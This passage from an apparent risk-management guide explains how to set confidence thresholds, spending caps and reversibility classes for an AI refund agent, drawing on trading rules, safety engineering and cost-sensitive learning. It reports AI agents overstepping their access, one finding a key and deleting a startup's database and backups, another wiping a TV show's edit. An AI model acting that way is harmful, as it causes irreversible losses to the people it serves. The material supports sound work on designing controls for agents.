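The payment formula also combines authenticated and exempt payments, which can hide a high fraud rate among the exempt ones. A company might authenticate €900 million of card payments with a fraud rate of 0.01 per cent and exempt another €100 million with a rate of 0.4 per cent. It would lose €90,000 on the first group and €400,000 on the second. The combined rate is 0.049 per cent, low enough to exempt payments of up to €250 from authentication, even though fraud is 40 times as common among the exempt payments. To avoid this problem, the retailer should base the agent's cap on selective risk, which counts only the refunds that no one reviewed.

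The last difference is who pays for mistakes. The EBA and ECB note that payment companies assume liability for unauthorised payments when they use an exemption, so a company that skips too many checks loses its own money. The retailer loses money when its agent pays a refund it did not owe, but the customer loses money when the agent wrongly refuses one. A cap based only on the retailer's losses would reward the agent for refusing valid claims, so upheld complaints would have to count towards the cap too.

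Two quarters is also a long time to wait when an agent can make thousands of errors in a day. Payment companies can tolerate this delay because their real-time analysis still examines every payment. A refund agent also needs a faster stop, which trading firms have been required to have for more than a decade.

### Limits on trading orders

A broker with direct access to a stock exchange can send thousands of orders a second, and a faulty program can spend more than the firm owns before anyone reacts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires controls that act before an order reaches the market and are designed to prevent orders that exceed "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds".

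The limit is an amount of money, and it applies to both single orders and total exposure. A broker needs one threshold for each customer and another for the whole firm, as well as controls against erroneous orders. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC does not specify the amount. In 2014 its staff answered common questions about the rule but gave no method for choosing a threshold. A summary on Mondaq quotes them as leaving the choice to "reasonable business judgment". A large bank and a small broker can therefore have very different limits, if each can justify its own.

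Regulators still examine how firms use that freedom. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists failures its examiners found. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business, and others could not document why theirs were reasonable. Some changed limits during the day without requiring approval, or had no procedure for reversing temporary changes.

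A refund team could easily make the last of these mistakes. A manager might raise the agent's cap from $500 to $1,000 to shorten the holiday queue, then forget to lower it in January. An expiry date on every temporary change would prevent that by restoring the old cap automatically.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest US stockbrokers, handling about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The market access rule was already in force, and Knight had a limit that could have stopped most of the damage, but no software enforced that limit.

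The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the error arose. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which sends orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting activated it on the missed server.

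The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. A counter had once stopped it when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight's unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit. The firm ended up with about $3.5 billion in long positions and $3.15 billion in short positions, together more than 3,000 times the limit. The limit was not connected to any control that could stop new orders, and Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit.

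Knight relied on people to watch its positions. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, so staff had to remember them. The screen gave no automatic alert when a position exceeded its limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up but could not quickly tell where it came from.

From about 8 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that the company later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, far less than its trading loss.

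One of Knight's controls checked orders individually and stopped those priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders that started the problem, and it would not have caught repeated orders at normal prices. The retailer's $500 cap on single refunds would similarly miss repeated refunds below the cap, so the gate needs a running total as well.

The retailer's 100,000 requests a year come to about 274 a day. If a faulty update made the agent pay every one of them wrongly, at the average cost of $80, the retailer would lose about $22,000 a day and use up its annual loss budget in less than six days. Nobody knows which refunds are wrong at the time the agent pays them, so the gate can count all refunds instead of just the wrong ones, and stop the agent when the daily total is far above normal.

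A running total would not catch an agent that pays the wrong customers at the usual pace, so the retailer would still need to check samples of refunds. The total should also include refunds that the agent has approved but the bank has not yet paid. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left out orders still waiting for execution, which made the firm's exposure look smaller than it was.

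### Failure-rate targets in engineering

Engineers set limits on how often a safety system may fail. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a chemical tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has one range of permitted failure rates for systems needed no more than once a year and another for systems needed more often or all the time.

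| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers can derive the level from the harm they want to prevent. Suppose the pressure in the tank would get dangerously high once every 10 years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion no more than once every 5,000 years. The safety system may then fail at most once in 500 times it is needed, which falls within SIL 2. If the system cannot meet that target, the operator has to improve it, add another layer of protection or make the process less dangerous.

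This calculation does transfer to agents, since the retailer derived its allowance of 1,500 wrong refunds a year in the same way. That allowance is about one error every six hours, whereas the most lenient target for a system in constant use, at the upper end of SIL 1, is one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The retailer can accept the higher rate because a wrong refund is much less serious than an explosion, but it could not accept that rate for an agent that operates the valve.

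Aircraft certification uses a similar calculation from the top down. Under European and US guidance for large aircraft, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The guidance began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it and divided that rate equally among them.

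An aircraft that misses the target gets no certificate until the maker changes the design. The maker must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A company could apply this second rule to its agents without knowing any probabilities. For example, the retailer could require that no single wrong output from the model can empty an account, and have a separate program enforce the cap.

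### Tolerable risk at work

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggests that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year is about the most that each worker in a large group should face. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the figure is 1 in 10,000. HSE considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups.

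HSE based these figures on risks people already lived with. The limit for workers reflected the risk in the most dangerous ordinary occupations, and the limit for the public was ten times stricter. A one-in-a-million risk is very small compared with the other risks of daily life. The figures are guidelines for judgement, and meeting the upper limit is not enough to satisfy the law.

Above the upper limit, an activity is unacceptable except in unusual circumstances. Between the two limits, the operator has to reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This is stricter than requiring only measures whose benefits exceed their costs. Under HSE's test, the operator would normally have to adopt a safety measure that costs £12,000 a year and prevents £10,000 worth of harm, because the cost is only slightly higher than the benefit.

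A company could use the same structure for harm to customers. The retailer might stop its agent if more than a certain number of customers a year were denied a valid refund, and take no further action if the number was very small. Between those two levels, it would keep paying for improvements even when they cost somewhat more than the losses they prevented. A loss budget alone gives less protection, because a team that is under budget has no reason to improve.

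The figures from workplace safety do not transfer to autonomous agents. Society has long experience of deaths at work, and most people agree on what counts as one, but there is no comparable record of agents treating customers wrongly.

### Why engineering targets are hard to apply to agents

An engineer can give a valve a failure rate because many identical valves have run for years under similar conditions. Most of their failures come from wear or random defects, so past rates predict future ones reasonably well. An agent may have a new underlying model every few months, and the requests it receives change with the season, the products and the customers' tactics, so last year's error rate may be a poor predictor of this year's.

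Agents also fail for different reasons than hardware does. An agent that misreads the returns policy repeats the error on every similar request, which engineers call a systematic failure. Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware faults but not for software errors, which they try to prevent through strict methods of design, review and testing. Aircraft regulators likewise specify how rigorously software must be developed, but don't assign it a failure probability.

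Those methods assume that engineers can state what the program should do and trace each requirement to the code. Nobody can trace a language model's decision to a line of code. Companies can apply the methods to the gate, which is ordinary software with a few simple rules, but can't use them to show that the agent's own decisions are correct.

Redundancy is the other basis of very low targets. If two safety systems each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. Failures are seldom fully independent, so engineers estimate the share that has a common cause. If that share is 5 per cent, both systems will fail together about once in 20,000 times, 50 times as often as if their failures were independent.

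A company might try the same approach by having a second agent check the first. If both run on the same model and read the same misleading message from a customer, most of their errors may have a common cause, so the second agent would add little protection. A fixed cap in the payment program is a better second layer because a misleading message cannot change it. Before claiming a very low combined error rate, a retailer has to measure how often both layers fail on the same case.

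Some agents have useful failure data. The retailer's first agent handles enough requests in a month to estimate an error rate of around 1 per cent, if staff check a sample of its decisions. This makes engineering-style targets realistic for frequent, minor errors. Rare, severe errors, such as disclosures of customer data, still need prohibitions and preventive controls.

### What AI frameworks say about thresholds

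AI frameworks tell companies to set limits but rarely provide any. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Each organisation has to set and document its own, taking into account the law, its industry and the people affected.

The NIST framework is firmer about extreme cases. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, development and use should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. The framework gives no probability or amount for these cases either, so someone has to decide in advance what counts as severe.

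Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is more specific about what makes an agent risky. Its risk factors include whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. These factors help a company decide which actions need human approval, but the company still has to choose the amount or confidence level that triggers approval. The retailer could use them to justify a lower cap for bank transfers than for store credit, which it can cancel.

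The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, applies to developers of AI models, not the companies that use them. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures such as restricting the model or withholding it from the market.

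The EU's AI Act does set a numeric threshold: it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer then faces additional duties. The threshold is easy to check, but it measures only the computation used in training, so the retailer can't use it to decide whether a $400 refund is safe to pay. A developer's risk tiers have the same limitation. They concern large-scale dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and a model that is acceptable by that standard can still misread a returns policy.

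The company that deploys the agent therefore has to set the limit and justify it. It can use the same standard as the trading rules, under which a broker chooses its own limit but has to document why that limit is reasonable for its business. For the $500 cap, the retailer would document the size of typical refunds, the cost of reviewing larger ones and the most the agent could lose in a day before the gate stopped it.

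## Sorting actions and estimating the cost of an error

An error by the European refund agent costs about €40 on a small request, €200 on a medium one and €2,000 on a large one. The agent's €80,000 budget covers errors on 1 per cent of its requests only if every error costs €40, as assumed so far. If the agent got 1 per cent of each group wrong, it would lose €60,000 on small requests, €90,000 on medium ones and €100,000 on large ones. The total of €250,000 is more than three times the budget. Large requests account for 40 per cent of that loss, though only one request in 40 is large.

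### Why one threshold for the whole agent fails

Suppose the gate lets every refund proceed at a confidence of 0.95 or more. At exactly 0.95, the expected loss is €2 on a small refund, €10 on a medium one and €100 on a large one. A review costs €4, but the retailer would skip it even on the large refunds. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would still leave an expected loss of €20 on a large refund at the threshold, and the retailer would spend €4 to review small refunds just below it, where the expected loss is about 40 cents.

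Besides paying refunds, the agent writes notes, corrects addresses and sends emails. A 5 per cent chance of error matters far less for a note that staff can delete than for an email that a customer has already read, so the retailer needs to sort the agent's actions before it sets any threshold.

### Four properties to sort by

Reversibility is usually the first criterion for sorting actions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, calls it the most important criterion for automating an action, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". The paper's other criteria are the severity of the harm, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and the chance that an attacker can shape the agent's inputs.

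*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly reversing an action: someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo button does not guarantee that all three are met. The paper's scale has five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
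| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone |

A store credit that the retailer can cancel before the customer spends it might be R2. A bank transfer that the retailer can recover only if the customer agrees to return it is closer to R3.

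Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale, with AI help, to 536 tools that agents use. Most of the tools only read data, but 203 change something, and Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 of those irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools, again with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were more severe. Toolmakers' hints are no safer to rely on, since they implied a different class for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints.

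Undoing an error can also destroy later work. In the same paper's experiments, restoring a saved file erased edits someone made after the agent's mistake. If the retailer restored yesterday's stock table to remove one wrong figure, it would also lose today's sales records.

The amount at stake is easier to measure, and it can differ greatly between two uses of the same tool. Effects on third parties are harder to contain because the company does not control what those people do next. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the severity of agents' actions. It ranks effects on other people above effects on the user's own files, and giving someone lasting access higher still. Changes to stored data range from adding a record, which leaves the old ones intact, to overwriting or deleting one.

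An action's class can depend on what the agent did before it. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats an outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list. In recorded runs, the rule would have required approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify, compared with 18 under a rule that only separates reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The whole improvement came from counting web page visits as a way for data to leak.

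More classes allow finer distinctions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve, including separate classes for drafting an email and sending it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too few classes cause the gate to block safe actions and too many make the classification hard to maintain.

### Chen's seven classes and their safe defaults

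*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes and then treats each action as an insurer would a small policy. The gate takes the class from the tool's specification and ignores how the agent describes the action, so an agent cannot make a deletion look harmless by calling it archiving. The gate checks the classes in the order below and uses the first that fits.

| Class | Test | Safe default | Example at the retailer |
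|---|---|---|---|
| External commitment | Binds someone outside the company's control | Pause and hand over to a person | Promise to a supplier |
| High monetary | Moves more money than the cap | Draft for human approval | Refund above the cap |
| Low monetary | Moves money within the cap | Run as proposed | €10 voucher |
| Destructive | Overwrites or removes data irreversibly | Log the proposal only | Deleting a customer account |
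| Modifying | Overwrites or removes data reversibly | Record the change without applying it | Correcting an address |
| Additive | Only adds data | Run as proposed | Internal note |
| Read-only | Changes nothing | Run as proposed | Looking up an order |

When an action fits more than one category, the order of the categories decides which one applies. A payment that also commits a supplier counts as an external commitment, because the company can estimate the cost of lost money but cannot cancel another party's obligation by itself. The cap between low and high amounts stays fixed however much reserve is left, so a large refund still counts as high when most of the reserve remains.

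The safe default is what the gate does when it will not run an action as proposed. For the four riskier classes, the gate records the proposed action without running it. Chen also counts emails to customers as external commitments, which would be a problem for a refund agent that ends every episode by sending one. The retailer could reasonably exempt emails that use fixed templates and keep the strict default for emails the agent writes itself.

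### A reserve that shrinks as the agent acts

In Chen's system, the agent starts with a reserve, and each action in the four riskier classes uses some of it. When the agent proposes an action, the gate estimates how much more the action could lose than its safe default and adds a margin for error. If the reserve covers that amount, the gate deducts it and issues a token that permits only this action. Otherwise, the gate uses the safe default. If the relevant data change before the action runs, the token becomes invalid and the gate must recalculate.

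In one of Chen's examples, a $500 refund requires 675 units. An agent with 1,000 units could issue one such refund and would have 325 left, so a second would go to a person. That would happen even if the first refund was correct, because the gate deducts the cautious estimate of the loss instead of the actual loss and does not return the difference.

Let α_s be the probability that action s loses more than its deduction. If these probabilities add up to no more than α, the probability that total losses ever exceed total deductions is at most α. For example, if α is 5 per cent and is split equally across 100 actions, each action can have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing more than its deduction.

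The guarantee depends on getting each of those small probabilities right, and Chen had not yet checked them on separate data. The method is also impractical over a year with 200,000 priced actions, because each action's chance of exceeding its deduction would have to be at most 1 in 4 million, and no retailer has enough past refunds to estimate a loss that rare. It is better suited to a short run of actions, such as one customer's requests in a month.

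### Results in four environments

Chen measured how much reserve the gate needed before it released half of the agent's authority, with riskier actions generally counting for more.

| Environment | Material | Reserve needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online retail | 30 recorded runs | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 recorded runs | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 replayed runs | 6,457 |

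Chen attributes the 22-fold range to how hard it is to reverse the most serious actions in each environment. The database figure mostly reflects one price, since deleting a table required about 6,400 units. With a reserve of 6,250, no run deleted a table and the average loss was $227. With 6,500, 53 per cent of runs carried out a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947. (Chen's text at one point places the database figure above 8,000, but it also reports a 55 per cent release at 8,000, which fits 6,457 better.)

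In the refund simulation, the average loss was $302 without any gate. With a fixed cap on each action, 75 per cent of the authority was released and the average loss was $287. With a reserve of 700 units, 77 per cent was released and the average loss fell to $147. Chen also penalised refusals of valid requests, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have scored best.

In a live test, three AI models worked on two database tasks. A reserve of 500 prevented losses in all 30 runs. With a reserve of 6,500, on the task where deleting a table was a mistake, two models deleted it in all five of their runs and the third did so in two of five. A reserve limits how much an agent can lose, but a large enough one still allows a mistaken deletion. Harms that the board has prohibited therefore have to be handled outside the reserve.

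None of these results measures a real company's losses. Chen chose the loss model, and 289 and 6,457 are in that model's units, so they do not show that a database agent is 22 times as risky as a refund agent. The retail and airline runs were old recordings, which cannot show how a customer would have reacted to a delay or refusal. The retailer can adopt the classes and the running deduction, but it has to work out its own costs.

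### What a wrong refund costs

Quinn and colleagues divide the cost of an incident into primary impact, such as investigation and compensation, and secondary impact, such as lost customers and fines. They warn that the secondary impact may be larger. For refunds, the retailer uses four components to estimate the cost of an error, averaged over refunds it should not have paid and valid refunds it refused.

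| Component | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly paid or withheld, after recoveries | €25 | €150 | €1,200 |
| Staff time to put it right | €8 | €15 | €100 |
| Customer harm and lost business | €6 | €30 | €300 |
| Disputes and legal costs | €1 | €5 | €400 |
| **Error cost** | **€40** | **€200** | **€2,000** |

Finance can fill in the first two rows from past cases. To estimate customer harm, the retailer can compare what customers spend in the year after a mistake with what similar customers spend, although this misses distress that does not affect sales.

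Legal exposure is the least certain component because the law on agents is still changing. A company can't count on avoiding liability by blaming its software. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot had acted independently (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks*). A US bill introduced in October 2026 would extend liability for computer crime to companies whose agents cause hacking damage.

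The review cost is €4: six minutes of a reviewer's time at €30 an hour, plus €1 for the customer's wait.

### Three-point estimates, event trees and simulation

The retailer has few past errors on large refunds, so it must rely on judgement. In a three-point estimate, an expert gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic figure. Quinn and colleagues give the example of a phishing attack that might cost $35,000, $50,000 or $80,000. The simple average is $55,000. A common alternative counts the most likely figure four times, which gives (35,000 + 4 × 50,000 + 80,000) ÷ 6 = $52,500.

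The retailer's staff estimated the average cost of a large error at €900 (low), €1,500 (most likely) and €5,100 (high). The weighted formula gives €2,000, and the simple average gives €2,500, which is 25% higher. Quinn and colleagues recommend asking several experts and averaging their low, most likely and high figures separately. They also suggest testing experts' confidence by asking whether they would bet $100 that the true value lies within their range.

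An event tree helps when the cost depends on what happens after the error. The analyst starts with the error, draws a branch for each possible consequence, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. Suppose one large error in ten leads to a formal dispute, and four disputes in ten end in a settlement costing €10,000. The chance of a settlement is 0.1 × 0.4 = 4 per cent, so the expected cost is 4 per cent of €10,000, which is the €400 in the table.

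Monte Carlo simulation shows how much such costs can vary from year to year. A computer draws a random outcome for each error, adds up the costs for the year and repeats the process thousands of times. With 50 large errors a year, the retailer would expect two settlements, costing a total of €20,000. In about 13 per cent of simulated years there would be no settlements, and in about 5 per cent at least five, costing €50,000 or more.

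The retailer should record a range alongside each error cost, because a single figure hides how much of it is guesswork.

| Request | Low | Most likely | High | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | €20 | €35 | €80 | €40 |
| Medium | €120 | €180 | €360 | €200 |
| Large | €900 | €1,500 | €5,100 | €2,000 |

At a confidence of 0.99, the expected loss on a large refund is between €9 and €51. The whole range is above the €4 review cost, so the gate should escalate the refund. For a medium refund at 0.97, the expected loss is between €3.60 and €10.80. This range includes the review cost, so the right decision depends on the true figure, and better data would be worth paying for. Fifty large errors could cost between €45,000 and €255,000, and the upper figure is more than three times the agent's annual loss budget for all requests.

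### Costs that an estimate can miss

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups.

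An analyst who priced only the routine task would have missed this action, because the danger came from a key that the agent happened to find. Even an analyst who considered a deletion might have assumed that the company could restore its data. The expected cost of a deletion depends mainly on who can delete the backups. Suppose restoring a database costs €5,000 and losing it for good costs €1 million. If backups fail in 1 per cent of cases, the expected cost is about €15,000. If the agent can also reach the backups, and they are lost in half of such deletions, it is about €500,000.

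The timing of a deletion can affect its cost more than the amount of data lost. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with production server access that reportedly wiped a finished season and months of work. An estimate based on file size, or even on the editors' wages, would have left out the cost of missing the release date. The same deletion a year earlier, before most of the editing, would have cost far less.

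Incidents like these help find branches missing from an event tree, but they are a poor source of probabilities. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, research by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Calculating a rate would also require the number of actions that agents carried out without damage, and companies have reasons not to disclose their own accidents. The retailer's records of near misses, such as deletions that the gate stopped, are a better basis for its estimates because the number of attempts is known.

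### Caps on amount

A spending cap works even when nobody can estimate the agent's confidence. In October 2026, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles for customers who shop through AI agents. They will be able to approve every purchase or let the agent buy up to a limit they set, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). Rijo's *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (2026) gives $50 and $100 as example limits and says the agents never see card numbers.

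According to *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026), such a threshold has three parts: a measure, a limit and an escalation path. The measure may be a single transaction, a running total or a change to a plan. The escalation path sets out who receives the request and what happens if nobody answers. In an example from the Ad Context Protocol, a standard for agents that buy advertising, an agent has a limit of $20,000 per transaction, which it cannot change, and proposes a $25,000 purchase. A person approves the purchase on condition that the seller reports on delivery every week.

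Cross describes caps that the payment system, rather than the agent, enforces. Cross also reports that the payment processor FIS has called for agents to have virtual cards with spending limits, lists of approved merchants and automatic expiry.

A cap on single payments does not limit their total. In Chen's tests, the gate refused a $500 refund but allowed ten $50 coupons, because each coupon was within the cap and used no reserve. Chen fixed this by adding up the payments to each customer over a period and requiring a reserve of 1.5 × (total − 50) units. Ten coupons then need 1.5 × 450 = 675 units, the same as one $500 refund. The gate also has to calculate the reserve for the whole set before allowing the first coupon, or the agent could pay several before the reserve ran out.

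Caps also go out of date. In 1994, US law let officials buy goods worth up to $2,500 without competing quotes, and a rule published in 2025 raised that limit to $15,000.

### Harms without a price and losses that fall on others

If the agent wrongly refuses a €150 refund, the retailer keeps the €150 and spends about €50 on staff time, lost business and disputes, so its own accounts show a gain of €100. To avoid rewarding such refusals, the retailer counts any money that a customer wrongly loses as its own loss when it estimates the cost of an error.

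The person who sets a limit may not be the one who pays when it fails. Walmart's customers choose their agents' spending limits, but Cross reports that under current card network rules, merchants bear the loss from disputed agent purchases by default. Customers may therefore set higher limits than they would if their own money were at risk.

Some harms have no convincing price. A late refund may merely annoy one customer but leave another unable to pay the rent, and the retailer usually can't tell which. It can try several values for the customer's distress and see whether the decision changes. If the gate would escalate a refusal whether the distress is valued at €5 or €50, the exact value doesn't matter. If the decision does change, management should choose the value openly instead of leaving it to the engineers.

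An average can also hide which customers are affected by errors. If 5 per cent of customers write in a language that the agent handles badly, and it gets 20 per cent of their requests wrong, those errors add only one percentage point to the overall error rate. They would also barely change a total in euros, especially if those customers mostly make small requests. For harms like this, the retailer needs a separate limit on the error rate for each group of customers, and should escalate a group's requests when the agent exceeds that limit.

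## Deriving a threshold from costs and a budget

A review costs the European shop €4, and an error costs it €40, €200 or €2,000, depending on the size of the request. From these figures, the shop can calculate how confident the agent should be to act without review. These thresholds minimise the total cost of errors and reviews, but they don't keep the agent within its €80,000 budget, so the shop has to include the budget in the formula too.

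### The break-even rule

Acting without review has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c_e, where p is the confidence and c_e the error cost. If the gate escalates the request, the retailer pays the review cost c_r whether or not the agent was right. The agent should act when that is cheaper:

(1 − p) × c_e < c_r

Dividing both sides by c_e and rearranging gives

p > 1 − c_r/c_e

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. It is 1 − 4/40 = 0.90 for small refunds, 1 − 4/200 = 0.98 for medium ones and 1 − 4/2,000 = 0.998 for large ones. At each threshold, the expected loss from acting is €4, the same as the cost of escalating.

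C. Chow published this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that Chow's system rejects a case when its expected loss exceeds the cost of rejection. The paper proves that two other goals lead to the same kind of rule: automating as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk below a target, and minimising selective risk while automating a fixed share of cases. For either goal, the best policy ranks cases by expected loss and sets a single cutoff. If the retailer's constraint were a shortage of reviewers, it would keep the ranking and move the cutoff.

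Ties in confidence can make the threshold hard to place. If the agent reports a confidence of exactly 0.95 for 20,000 refunds, raising the threshold slightly above 0.95 sends all 20,000 to reviewers. Franc and colleagues derived a solution in which the system accepts a random share of the tied cases to hit the target exactly.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) covers the general case, in which every combination of decision and outcome has its own cost or benefit. In one example, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by annoying a customer whose legitimate payment it refuses. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. For a payment of x dollars, the bank should approve if the probability that it is legitimate is at least (x + 20)/(1.02x + 40). The threshold rises with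 the amount, from about 60 per cent for a $10 payment to 85 per cent for $100 and 96 per cent for $1,000.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the rule to agents built on language models and proves that 1 − c_r/c_e is the only threshold with the lowest expected cost. However, if no requests have a confidence near that value, nearby thresholds do equally well. The proof assumes that confidence is perfectly calibrated and that a review costs only the reviewer's labour. If reviewers miss some errors, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) subtracts their error rate from the threshold.

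### What belongs in the review cost

The €4 includes €3 for the reviewer's time and €1 for the customer's wait. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, counts only review time multiplied by the hourly rate. On that basis, the retailer's review cost would be €3, and its thresholds would rise to 0.925, 0.985 and 0.9985. The gate would then escalate more requests and keep more customers waiting.

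The calculation changes if the only alternative to acting is to refuse. An escalated customer with a valid claim still gets the refund, but a refused one does not. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, a test of when language models should answer questions, give a correct answer a value of 1, a wrong answer a cost of L and the refusal of an answerable question a cost of C_R. A model should then answer when

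p ≥ (L − C_R)/(1 + L)

With C_R set at 2, as in the paper's main tests, answering a question on which an error costs 10 requires 73 per cent confidence. The break-even rule would require 80 per cent because it assigns no value to a correct answer. The retailer would need the paper's rule if no reviewer was available when requests arrived and the agent had to either pay or refuse.

A company also has to measure all costs from the same starting point. Suppose finance counts the €4 cost of a review twice, once as a saving from acting and once as a cost of escalating. The gap between the two choices is then €8 instead of €4, and the threshold for small refunds falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

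Elkan found a subtler mistake in a widely used set of German credit data. Its cost table charges a bank 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away someone who would have repaid, and nothing for a correct decision. But turning someone away leaves the bank with the same money whether or not that person would have repaid. The 1 is a missed profit, so the table should either drop it and count the profit on good loans instead, or measure every outcome against that profit.

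Elkan compares a bank that has one customer of each of the four types with a bank that has four customers who all repay. The second bank ends up 8 better off, but the table shows a difference of only 6. The bank should lend at a repayment probability of 5/6 or more under either method, but the mistake makes the totals wrong, and the retailer needs to compare those totals with its loss budget.

### Reading a threshold backwards

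Many companies start with a round threshold such as 0.90. Under the rule, the ratio of error cost to review cost is 1/(1 − threshold), so a threshold of 0.90 implies that an error costs 10 times as much as a review.

| Threshold | Error cost as a multiple of review cost | Error cost if a review costs €4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | €8 |
| 0.75 | 4 | €16 |
| 0.90 | 10 | €40 |
| 0.95 | 20 | €80 |
| 0.99 | 100 | €400 |
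| 0.999 | 1,000 | €4,000 |

A fixed threshold of 0.90 is right only if an error costs ten times as much as a review, as it does for the European shop's small refunds. For a large refund, an agent acting at that threshold would accept an expected loss of €200 to save a €4 review. The threshold of 0.95 for the retailer's first agent matches its costs, since an error costs $80 and a review $4.

This gives managers who don't work with probabilities a way to challenge a threshold. An engineer who proposes 0.99 to be safe is assuming that an error costs €400, and the head of customer service can judge whether that is plausible. The table also shows that a small change in a high threshold greatly changes the assumed cost, since moving from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten.

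DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred implicit thresholds from the decisions of eight language models. The thresholds ranged from 53 per cent to over 100 per cent, which is a good reason to have the gate, rather than the agent, apply the rule.

### What biased confidence costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also proved that a constant bias in confidence raises expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. If the agent overstates its confidence by μ, the true confidence at the threshold is μ lower than it appears. When the bias is small, the gate mishandles only requests close to break-even, where errors cost little. As the bias grows, the gate also mishandles requests further from break-even, where each error costs more.

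If the agent overstates its confidence by 0.03 on every request, its true confidence at the threshold for small refunds is 0.87. The expected loss is then €5.20, which is €1.20 more than a review costs. At the thresholds for medium and large refunds, the expected losses are €10 and €64, which are €6 and €60 more than a review costs. The excess is the bias times the error cost, so the same bias costs 50 times as much on a large refund as on a small one.

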